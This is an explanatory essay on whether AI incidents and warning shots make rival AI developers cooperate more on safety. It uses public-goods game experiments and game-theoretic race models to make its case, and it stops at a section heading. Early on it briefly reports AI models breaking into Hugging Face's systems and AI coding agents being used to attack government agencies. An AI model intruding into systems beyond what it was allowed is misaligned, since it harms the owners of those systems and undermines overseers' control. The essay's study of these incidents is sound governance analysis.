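# Do AI incidents and warning shots increase cooperation on safety investment among developers?

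## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Companies that develop advanced AI compete for customers, staff and technical leadership, but they share an interest in avoiding disasters that would hurt them all, whichever company was at fault. An incident in which an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, reminds every developer of that interest. It is an open question in AI governance whether such incidents make rival developers more willing to contribute money, staff or information to safety work that benefits them all, or to exercise restraint for the same purpose.

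An incident is evidence that safety work is worth more to every developer than they had assumed, but cooperation may not increase, because each developer still comes out ahead if the others pay for that work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the same tension in terms of speed. A firm may reason that if it slows down a rival will press ahead, yet a disaster would end the profits of both. In the paper, racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding back so that safety work can keep up. An incident makes racing look more dangerous, but it does not by itself stop a rival from racing.

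### Incidents, near misses and warning shots

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. In 2025 and 2026, for example, attackers used AI coding agents to exploit weaknesses at nine Mexican government agencies and compromised large amounts of private data (discussed in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a narrower definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) limits incidents to events that cause actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an "AI hazard". This distinction suits a regulator who wants to count harms, but the wider definition is better for studying how developers react, because a close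 call can frighten a company as much as a small loss can.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The best-known example involving a computer occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. *It's going to take a catastrophic event* (Cuthbertson, 2025) opens with that night, then reports experts' fear that only a catastrophe will make people take AI risks seriously.

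A warning shot is an incident that falls well short of catastrophe but that observers take as evidence of much worse to come. The usual example from outside AI is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether that incident was a warning shot depends on how people interpret it.

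People use the term "warning shot" in different ways. According to *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry on the website AISafety.info, some people apply it to any AI-caused event that inspires concern. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves it for a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) by increasing concern about later catastrophes. This second definition makes the beneficial effect part of the meaning, so every warning shot works by definition. Defining the term by how observers interpret the event is better here because it leaves their response as something to find out. That response matters because many researchers expect harmful incidents or near misses to be necessary before strict and costly measures become politically feasible, as Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination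 Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### Safety as a collective action problem

A public good is something that benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not pay for it. Some safety work fits this description well. If one developer publishes a method for detecting deception in AI models, its rivals can use the method the next day. The same goes for a common test that every developer can run, or for information about attackers who are targeting AI companies. Securing one's own servers is mostly a private good, since the company that pays is the company that avoids the theft. (Only mostly: a thief who steals a dangerous model can harm people with no connection to its owner.)

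In theory, companies will invest too little in safety work that also benefits others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that exploratory safety research has large spillovers and upfront fixed costs, and describes a joint research venture among AI firms as a way to provide what is essentially a public good. Mengesha similarly argues that preparing for failures benefits many parties, while the burden falls on whoever slows development, narrows a product's release or keeps staff on standby. Competition does not reduce every kind of safety spending, though. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may underinvest in safety because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the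 industry's profit.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, give the general account in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Customer preferences, court-awarded damages and regulatory fines give companies in most industries reasons to make safe products. Askell and colleagues argue that these reasons are weaker in AI because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, the harm often falls on third parties, and little regulation targets the technology. The point about regulation is now somewhat out of date, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still finds weak incentives where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Competition adds a reason to cut safety work. A company that does so to gain speed improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. Each company ends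 up in about the place it would have held anyway, but all have built riskier systems.

Askell and colleagues put this into a simple table of payoffs for two companies, each of which either cooperates (develops responsibly) or defects. Call a company's payoff *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the other cooperating, it should cooperate when

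$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d.$$

Five things therefore favour cooperation: high trust in the other company (a larger *p*), a large shared gain (a large *a*), little to lose from being the only careful one (a *b* that is not too low), little to gain from exploiting a careful rival (a small *c*), and a large shared loss if nobody is careful (a small *d*).

An incident most obviously lowers *d*. In an invented example with *a* = 10, *b* = 2, *c* = 8 and *d* = 6, a company should cooperate only if it thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is above two thirds. If an incident leads the company to believe that *d* is really 4, this threshold falls to one half. If the same incident also shows that being careful alone offers little protection from a careless rival, so that *b* drops from 2 to 1, the threshold is 0.6, which reverses part of the fall. If *c* had been 12 from the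 start, cooperation would have been the worse choice at any level of trust, both before and after the incident. The effect of an incident therefore depends on how much a company can gain by exploiting a careful rival, which the incident may not change. An incident can also raise or lower *p*, for instance by revealing that a rival had been careless all along.

### Five levels of cooperation

Companies can cooperate in this sense by agreeing on a minimum level of safety, and still compete on everything above it. Askell and colleagues concede that a choice between two options is too crude, since companies can invest more or less and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping its word. A finer scale has five levels, ordered roughly from least to most demanding for companies.

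1. Public statements. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing the frontier of AI development, and, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.
2. A firm's own safety spending, such as hiring more people to test its models before release.
3. Shared information or joint testing, where rivals pass on what they know about threats or examine one another's systems.
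4. Pooled money or staff. The American nuclear industry did this after Three Mile Island when it created and funded a private body to evaluate its plants, an example in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).
5. Agreed restraint, where rivals accept the same limit on what they build or how fast they build it.

A firm's own safety spending is not enough to count as cooperation. Askell and colleagues count it when the firm spends on the understanding that others will do the same, but from outside this looks the same as a firm protecting its own product and reputation. After an incident, a developer has selfish reasons to fix the weakness that was exposed. Statements are also hard to classify. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. This is a promise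 of restraint, but because only one company made it, it belongs on the first level until somebody acts on it or a rival binds itself in return. Each piece of evidence, whether from laboratory experiments, other industries or the AI companies themselves, bears on particular levels, and a rise on one level need not mean a rise on the next.

### The public-goods game

Most of the controlled evidence comes from the public-goods game, an experiment in which each player divides money between a private account and a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and splits it equally among all the players, whether or not they gave. The money a player has to divide at the start of a round is the endowment. In the usual linear version,

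$$\text{payoff} = \text{endowment} - \text{own contribution} + m \times \text{total contributions}.$$

The marginal per capita return, *m*, is the amount each player gets back for every unit that anyone puts in the pot. The game is a dilemma when *m* is below 1 but *m* times the number of players is above 1, because a player who contributes then loses money while the group as a whole gains.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used groups of four players, each with 20 tokens, and set *m* = 0.4. Each token put in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, including the one who gave it, for a group total of 1.6. If everyone keeps everything, each player ends with 20. If everyone gives everything, the pot holds 80 and each player gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. If three players give everything and one gives nothing, the pot holds 60 and each player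 gets 24 from it. The givers end with 24, and the free rider ends with 20 + 24 = 44.

An endowment shock is a sudden loss or gain in that money, not chosen by the players. It can be individual, affecting one member of the group, or collective, affecting all of them at once. A collective loss that cuts every endowment from 20 to 12 gives the following payoffs.

| What the players do | Endowment of 20 | Endowment of 12 |
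|---|---|---|
| All four keep everything | 20 each | 12 each |
| All four give everything | 32 each | 19.2 each |
| One keeps, three give: the free rider | 44 | 26.4 |
| One keeps, three give: each giver | 24 | 14.4 |

The shock makes every payoff smaller but doesn't change the selfish choice. A player who moves a token from the pot to the private account gains 1 and loses 0.4, a net gain of 0.6 at any endowment, so a purely selfish player gives nothing before or after the shock. The same is true of individual shocks. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* allows each player a different endowment, and whether the linear game is a dilemma still depends only on the multiplier and the number of players. The shock does reduce the most that people can give, which matters when interpreting results. A player who gives 8 of 20 tokens before the shock and 6 of 12 after it has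 given fewer tokens but raised the share from 40% to 50%.

In single-round games, real players contribute about half of their endowment on average, and many give everything or nothing, according to the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017). Zelmer's meta-analysis of 27 studies, cited in *Aging and wisdom*, found an average contribution of 37.7%.

To find out why, Fischbacher and Gächter asked 140 students in Zurich how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group, from 0 to 20. About 55% were conditional cooperators, players who contribute if others do. Another 23% gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. A further 12% raised their contributions with those of others up to a point and then lowered them, and the remaining 10% followed no clear pattern.

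The same students also played ten rounds in groups that the experimenters reshuffled each time. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions, by roughly 0.6 of a token per round. This decline is the usual result, and Perc and colleagues describe it as remarkably consistent across cultures. In the Zurich data, partial matching by conditional cooperators could explain the decline even without free riders. Most conditional cooperators matched others only in part, and on average, a player who expected the rest to give 8 would give about 4.4. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who matched others exactly, contributions stayed at 8. A one-time burst of generosity after a shock would therefore probably fade in the same way. Because giving declines anyway, a drop after a shock is little evidence of the shock's effect without a comparison group that had no shock.

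### Four channels for a response

Losing money does not change which choice is in a person's self-interest, so any response beyond the effect of a smaller budget must come from something else the event changes. The four main candidates are beliefs about danger, beliefs about others, concerns about fairness, and the return from cooperating.

An incident changes developers' beliefs about danger when they conclude from it that a disaster is more likely, or would be worse, than they had thought. The linear game contains no disaster, so experimenters test this with the collective-risk game, in which group members may lose what they have kept if the group misses a target.

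Beliefs about others matter because many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they expect others to do so. A developer that expects its rivals to spend more on safety after an incident may spend more itself, even if its view of the danger has not changed. An incident can also lower a developer's expectations of its rivals and lead it to spend less. In the Zurich experiment, players based their expectations partly on what others had contributed in the previous round, and a developer that learns of a rival's carelessness has similar grounds to expect less from it.

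Concern for fairness can lead people to act against their own financial interest. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Perc and colleagues report that about half of responders reject offers below 30% of the sum. After an incident at one company, the others may feel that the company at fault should pay for the repairs. If the same harm strikes all of them through no fault of their own, equal contributions may seem natural.

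A changed return means that safety work actually benefits the developer doing it more than before, say because customers now demand it or a court will now award damages for its absence. In the game this is a rise in *m*. If *m* went from 0.4 to 1.1, each token given would return 1.1 to the giver, and even a selfish player would contribute everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a warning shot will do little to slow an AI race unless it changes the underlying payoffs. In practice a changed return is hard to separate from changed beliefs about danger, since a developer that sees more danger also expects more benefit from safety work. New laws, contracts and insurance terms would be evidence of a changed return, and changed forecasts of harm would be evidence of changed beliefs.

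## What models of an AI race predict when the danger looks greater

Economists who model an AI race usually describe the danger with two numbers, the chance of a disaster and the loss it would cause. A warning shot is news that raises the players' estimates of one or both. The models differ on how this affects the race. In one, a larger loss doesn't slow the race and may speed it up. In two others, enough danger makes mutual restraint stable, but the players may keep racing if each expects the other to.

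Most of this work is about restraint in deciding when to deploy a system or how fast to develop it. In some models, firms also choose how much of their own effort to put into safety. None centres on a common fund for safety research, so we can learn more from them about agreed restraint and firms' own spending than about pooled money or shared testing.

### A shared disaster can drop out of the decision

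*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, has two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and creates value *V*. The leader then keeps a share 1 − *S* of that value and the follower gets *S*. With probability 1 − π the system causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

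$$\text{Leader} = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$\text{Follower} = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

The follower faces the same disaster with the same probability, because holding back only means that the rival deploys instead. Going first pays when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Subtracting one from the other removes (1 − π)*D*, and what remains is

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

*D* has vanished, so a player who learns that a disaster would be twice as bad has no more reason to wait than before.

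The cost of disaster still affects whether deployment is worthwhile. A leader who counts its own expected losses gains from deploying only above a second, higher value of *V*, and the two players together gain only above a third, because the disaster harms both. Tan calls the range between the first and second values the suicide region. In it, a player deploys at an expected loss because the alternative is to let the rival deploy. The table gives the three values for an invented case with *I* = 20 and *S* = 0, so that the winner takes everything.

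| Value of AGI above which... | π = 0.8, *D* = 100 | Disaster costs more: π = 0.8, *D* = 200 | Disaster is likelier: π = 0.5, *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| going first beats waiting | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| the leader expects a profit | 50 | 75 | 140 |
| the two players together expect a gain | 75 | 125 | 240 |

Tan discusses warning shots as news about *D*, but a warning shot could equally convince developers that a disaster is more probable. Because π does not cancel, this changes the point at which racing begins, which rises from 25 to 40 in the example (last column). This is a weak form of caution. The player waits longer only because a system that is less likely to work is less likely to repay its cost, and the range in which the player deploys at an expected loss gets much wider.

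A warning shot can also lead a player to deploy sooner. Suppose a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. If it holds back, it is exposed to the rival's riskier launch, which adds *D* × (0.8 − 0.7) to the value of going first. Tan calls this the saviour premium. With *D* = 100, it lowers the first threshold from 25 to 12.5. With *D* = 200, the threshold is zero, and the player would deploy a system of almost no commercial value to keep its rival from deploying one.

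For a player who believes its own system is the less safe of the two, the same formula implies the reverse, that the threshold rises with *D*. The paper does not discuss this case. An incident that exposes one developer's carelessness might therefore slow that developer down and speed up its rivals, if the rivals conclude that they should win the race.

Because *D* cancels, Tan expects little from a warning shot unless it leads players and regulators to alter the payoffs. Private liability would do this by charging the leader alone. Before deploying, a developer would post capital in escrow or through a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Since the follower does not pay, the charge survives the subtraction. In the model a liability of 2*D* makes the leader wait until deployment is good for both players, which in the first column of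 the table means until *V* reaches 75. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller sums still raise the threshold. (The formula also charges the leader only if the system turns out to be unsafe, whereas the proposed deposit is forfeit for lack of a certificate, so the factor of two is a rough guide at best.)

Prize-sharing instead makes finishing second more valuable. In the example, giving the follower a third of the value has the same effect as the full liability. If *D* doubles, the necessary share rises to 40%. If the follower gets half, nobody gains anything by going first.

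### A high enough cost can make restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result from similar assumptions. It models two countries, but the same calculations apply to two firms. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to build AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm *k* from a misaligned or misused system.

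A player who accelerates while the rival holds back gains

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) - k.$$

When the first term is larger than *k*, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. When *k* is larger, a player facing a careful rival does better by being careful too. Mutual restraint is then stable, and the game becomes a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the other does. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, the game changes type at *k* = 20.

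| What the players do | Payoffs when *k* = 10 | Payoffs when *k* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

A warning shot that raised *k* from 10 to 30 would thus remove the temptation to cheat on a careful rival, but not the other reason to race. Against a rival who accelerates anyway, a player gets 30 by accelerating and 10 by holding back, and this gap of 20 is the same at every value of *k*. The shared cost cancels out here too, for the reason Tan gives, which is that the disaster will happen regardless of what the second player does.

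The two papers are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Let *p* again be the probability a player assigns to the rival holding back. From the payoffs above, restraint is the better choice when *p* × *k* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 20 in the example. This requires *p* to be above two thirds at *k* = 30, but only above one third at *k* = 60. A greater danger therefore lowers the *p* needed for restraint, but if *p* is zero, restraint is not the better choice however great the danger. Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that they describe the choice before a race begins. Once a race is under way, Tan argues, each side takes the other's acceleration for granted, which amounts to assuming that *p* is close to zero.

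In a second version of the game, the players choose again in every round until AGI arrives and collect smaller returns along the way. Restraint is easier to sustain if it brings good returns in the meantime and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. A spectacular incident may show that AI is more capable, as well as more dangerous, than rivals had assumed. If they conclude that AGI is close, they will give the final prize more weight relative to the steady returns, which makes restraint harder to sustain as long as the advantage of accelerating still exceeds the shared loss.

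Abraham and colleagues also point out that in every version of the game, a player wants to accelerate if it believes the other will, so restraint depends on some way to verify what the other is doing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to such a game could create conditions for cooperation.

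### Racing and pacing over time

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each slow down, watch what the other does and speed up again. Each firm sets its development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and its capability is whatever it has built up so far. The capability frontier is the capability of the firm that is ahead. The safety threshold rises as alignment research and public institutions improve, at a constant speed *g* that is slower than full-speed development. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, the yearly rate at which a disaster would occur, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

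The firms cannot change *g*, so the model does not include safety spending. They choose only between restraint and speed. Pacing here means keeping the frontier at the safety threshold.

The formulas are simplest if the hazard is constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Let *h* be that hazard and *r* the rate at which firms discount future profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Starting from a tie at the threshold, the value of each course, in multiples of a firm's initial yearly profit, is

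$$\text{both pace} = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad \text{both race} = \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+h}.$$

With *r* = 0.10, α − β = 0.05 and *g* = 0.5, profits grow by 5% a year if both firms race and by 2.5% if both pace. Joint pacing is worth 13.3 years of initial profit whatever the hazard, because pacing firms never face it. Joint racing is worth 16.7 years of initial profit at a hazard of 1% a year and 11.1 at 4%. The two are worth the same at a hazard of 2.5%.

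These joint payoffs show which course the firms would pick if they could choose together. But a firm choosing alone has to consider what its rival will do, so we also need to know when each course is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same.

Pacing can be an equilibrium only if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), which in the example is again 2.5%. Below that, either firm can stop pacing and race, guaranteeing itself at least the joint racing payoff whatever its rival does. Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α. If a firm's rival will never slow down, each year the firm holds at the safety threshold spares it a year of hazard *h*, but leaves its capability 1 − *g* lower than if it had raced, which reduces its profits by roughly (1 − *g*)α. The firm therefore benefits from holding back only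 if the hazard is larger than that loss.

This upper cutoff depends on α itself, so it can vary even when α − β stays at 0.05. It is 5% if a rival's progress hurts a lot (α = 0.10, β = 0.05) and 3% if it hurts little (α = 0.06, β = 0.01).

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria when α = 0.10, β = 0.05 | Equilibria when α = 0.06, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 13.3 | racing | racing |
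| 4% | 11.1 | 13.3 | racing and pacing | pacing |
| 6% | 9.1 | 13.3 | pacing | pacing |

Suppose an incident convinces both firms that the hazard is 4% rather than 1%, in an industry where rivals hurt each other a lot. Both would now prefer that both pace rather than both race, by 13.3 to 11.1. But if each expects the other to keep racing, each does best to race too, and the incident does not visibly change their behavior. A rise from 3% to 4.5% would not change which equilibria exist. Racing becomes unstable only if the hazard rises above 5%.

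A firm that slows down alone may lose only a little. In a numerical example where the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that a small leader who slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing straight away. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms racing. Each firm would need a reason to expect its rival to slow down too, and an incident might provide one if it were public enough for each firm to know that the other had drawn the same lesson. The theory does not determine which equilibrium people would reach, so this has to be tested in experiments, including one in which human players compete in a simplified AI race.

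A late warning can also be less useful than an early one. Once the frontier is above the threshold, existing systems stay risky until safety catches up, so a pause doesn't remove the danger at once. The model's formulas imply that the two tied firms in the example above are better off pausing than racing on only if safety will catch up within about 3.2 years at a hazard of 4%, or about 5.7 years at 6%. An incident therefore makes a pause more attractive if it shows that the hazard is higher than the firms believed, but it can make a pause look too long to be worthwhile if it shows that safety is further behind than they believed.

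The firms in this model know the hazard from the start. Comparing a world with a 1% hazard to one with a 4% hazard shows how incentives differ, but it leaves out the period after an incident when firms disagree about what it meant.

### Why the predictions differ

Much of the disagreement is about whether waiting makes a firm safer. Tan compares the AGI race to nuclear weapons. A state that refrains from a first strike is safe for the time being, so disaster does not enter its payoff from waiting and cannot cancel out of the comparison with striking. The threshold for striking therefore rises with the damage from war. In Tan's AGI race, a firm that waits still faces disaster because another firm launches instead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on the frontier, which the leading firm sets. The leader can therefore reduce the danger to itself by slowing down, at least until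 its rival catches up. A trailing firm's speed does not affect the hazard while it stays behind. If this is right, the leading developer's reaction to an incident matters far more than the reactions of the others.

The models also differ about the value of second place. Tan sets the follower's share near zero, arguing that AGI would give its first owner military, political and economic dominance. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no finishing line, and a firm that falls behind keeps earning, though less, and can catch up. Abraham and colleagues do not fix the gap between *A* and *B*, and show that cooperation gets easier as it narrows. Tan's result is sensitive to this assumption, since raising the follower's share to one third eliminates the suicide region in the example above.

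The models also differ in whether firms can respond to each other's moves. Tan models a single decision at the end of the race, after which no firm can reward or punish another. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever once either stops pacing. This threat is credible in the lower part of the danger range, where racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race wants to race too.

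Tan's assumptions are most plausible for two states near the end of a race, each fearing domination by the other. Firms that sell AI models to the same customers can usually still profit from second place, and each can react to the other's releases. The less pessimistic models therefore seem closer to the position of AI developers, as long as no developer expects a rival to pull decisively ahead. Smaller incidents also tend to cost the firm responsible more than its competitors, for instance through lost customers or lawsuits. In Tan's framework, such costs are a modest private liability, so even there an incident that revealed them would give developers some reason to wait.

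### What secrecy does to restraint

A firm can punish a rival for racing only if it finds out. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability and the firm earns nothing from it. A firm that secretly switches to full speed builds a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag before its rival can respond. Pacing is impossible at a low hazard, however short the lag, and can survive any lag at a high hazard. At hazards in between, it lasts only if the lag is short enough.

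How short the lag must be depends heavily on the danger. In the example with α = 0.10 and β = 0.05, restraint can survive a lag of up to about six and a half months at a hazard of 2.6% a year, about 2.9 years at 3% and about 11 years at 4%. A warning shot that raises the perceived hazard would therefore let restraint survive more secrecy. But close to the lower cutoff, a few months between building a model and releasing it could be enough to end restraint. Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

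An older and very influential model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), seems to support the opposite conclusion. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus *s*, since precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and any disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

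When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team gets (1 − *e*)*s* by accepting defeat. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would get it about *s* − Δ. It gives up if the first payoff is at least as large as the second, so the leader can stay ahead with safety of up to Δ/*e* (or full safety, if Δ is larger than *e*). If enmity, *e*, is 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows safety of 0.4 and leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of only 0.05, the chance is 90%.

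When each team knows only its own capability, it cannot react to a close rival, and the weak teams take the large risks. Whether this is worse than teams knowing each other's capabilities depends on the enmity between them. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.5.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
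|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The risk is always lowest when teams don't know where they stand in the race, because they then have little to gain from cutting corners on safety. The other two columns differ only slightly here, and which one shows less risk depends on the level of enmity.

A warning shot is also more useful in this model than in Tan's. Enmity measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster. If winning is worth 100, a rival's win 60 and a disaster 0, enmity is 40/100, or 0.4. If an incident persuades the teams that a disaster is worth −100, enmity falls to 40/200, or 0.2, and a leader with a given lead can maintain twice as much safety, up to the maximum. The severity of a disaster matters here because a team that cuts its own safety to win makes a disaster more likely. The effect disappears if enmity stays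 at 1, because teams then consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, however severe the disaster is.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins. A better performance only raises the chance of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. Public information leads rivals to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners if they learn they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In the paper's main illustration, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is the more dangerous condition once decisiveness passes 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 about 95%.

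Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production. American planners could not check his claims and privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so they built quickly. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness would probably have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect. It showed the Americans that a close rival had just passed them, and they hurried their own delayed satellite programme. These cases illustrate the mechanism but do not test it, because fear, prestige and domestic politics were also involved.

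Another of their results concerns safety as a public good. In the basic model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides spend less on safety, because part of what each spends protects a victory that may go to its rival. With enmity of 0.9 and equal responsibility for the risk, their formula for players who do not know their own capability gives a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions count (as long as neither level reaches the maximum). An incident during a lagging developer's internal testing could draw attention to this problem, but would not by itself solve it.

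All three findings on secrecy can be true because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh study whether a firm can tell, in time to respond, that its rival has stopped pacing. This knowledge helps because the race continues and the firms have some restraint to protect. Armstrong and colleagues model a single contest with no such restraint, in which firms learn how close a rival is and take more risks when it is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the harm from learning this depends on how reliably a small lead decides the outcome.

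The two kinds of knowledge can still have opposing effects in practice. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from deployment but destabilise it near the end, when the trailing side sees that its rival is about to finish and launches an unsafe system first. Tan proposes combining monitoring with prize-sharing. Incidents raise the same difficulty, because when one company's models carry out a break-in, its rivals learn something about what those models can do. The same event may therefore leave developers more worried about both disaster and falling behind.

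### Why racing firms may sincerely ask for common rules

Some developers call publicly for limits on AI while spending heavily to build it faster. Amodei, for example, called for pacing the frontier while heading a company at the front of the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't assume such statements are insincere. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. Spreading the same total resources across more firms shifts a larger share into speed and raises the risk from AGI.

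When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda gives a reason similar to Tan's in an article by the authors' policy school, UChicago Harris (2026): a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. By the same reasoning, a warning shot that lowered the expected value of AGI could convince every firm that the race was a mistake without making any of them willing to quit.

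In that position a firm can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, because it gains little by slowing down alone with no guarantee that its rivals will follow, but may gain a good deal if they do. The model also implies that firms can slow down without a common rule. If one firm convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be believable, and a speech is easy to take back, so even a sincere call for rules after an incident counts only as a public statement when measuring cooperation.

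Firms would make the same speeches if they wanted regulation to shield them from competition. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cannot rule this out, and some of its policy results would suit an established firm. In the model, consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A firm would give better evidence of sincerity by proposing a rule that burdens it at least as much as its smaller rivals.

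Prize-sharing is one commitment that would bind whichever firm wins. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add it to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Each firm promises to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. This reduces the difference between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lower enmity. For example, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.8 would have a safety level of 0.375. If all firms pledge half the prize to causes they value at 80% of a win of their own, effective enmity falls to 0.44 and safety rises to 0.675.

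Bova and colleagues find that firms benefit from joining under a wide range of conditions, and benefit most when the competition is most dangerous. The pledge takes effect only once every competitor has joined, so no firm is bound alone. This suggests that an incident might encourage firms to join even in a race that fear alone cannot slow, since firms that see more danger have more to gain from the pledge. In the model, though, the danger comes from the terms of the competition, not from news of an accident. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that a firm that had won profits on this scale might be powerful enough to break its promise.

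## Experiments in which players suffer a sudden loss

Experiments with a shared pot resemble pooled money more closely than the race models do, and they show how people behave rather than how a calculating player would. A smaller endowment doesn't change the selfish choice, so something else must explain any change in the share that players give.

In most of these experiments, players decide how much to give knowing that a loss may follow, so the results show how people respond to the threat of a loss. There is less evidence on people who have already suffered a loss, whose position is closer to that of a developer after an incident.

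### Individual and collective shocks in Senegal

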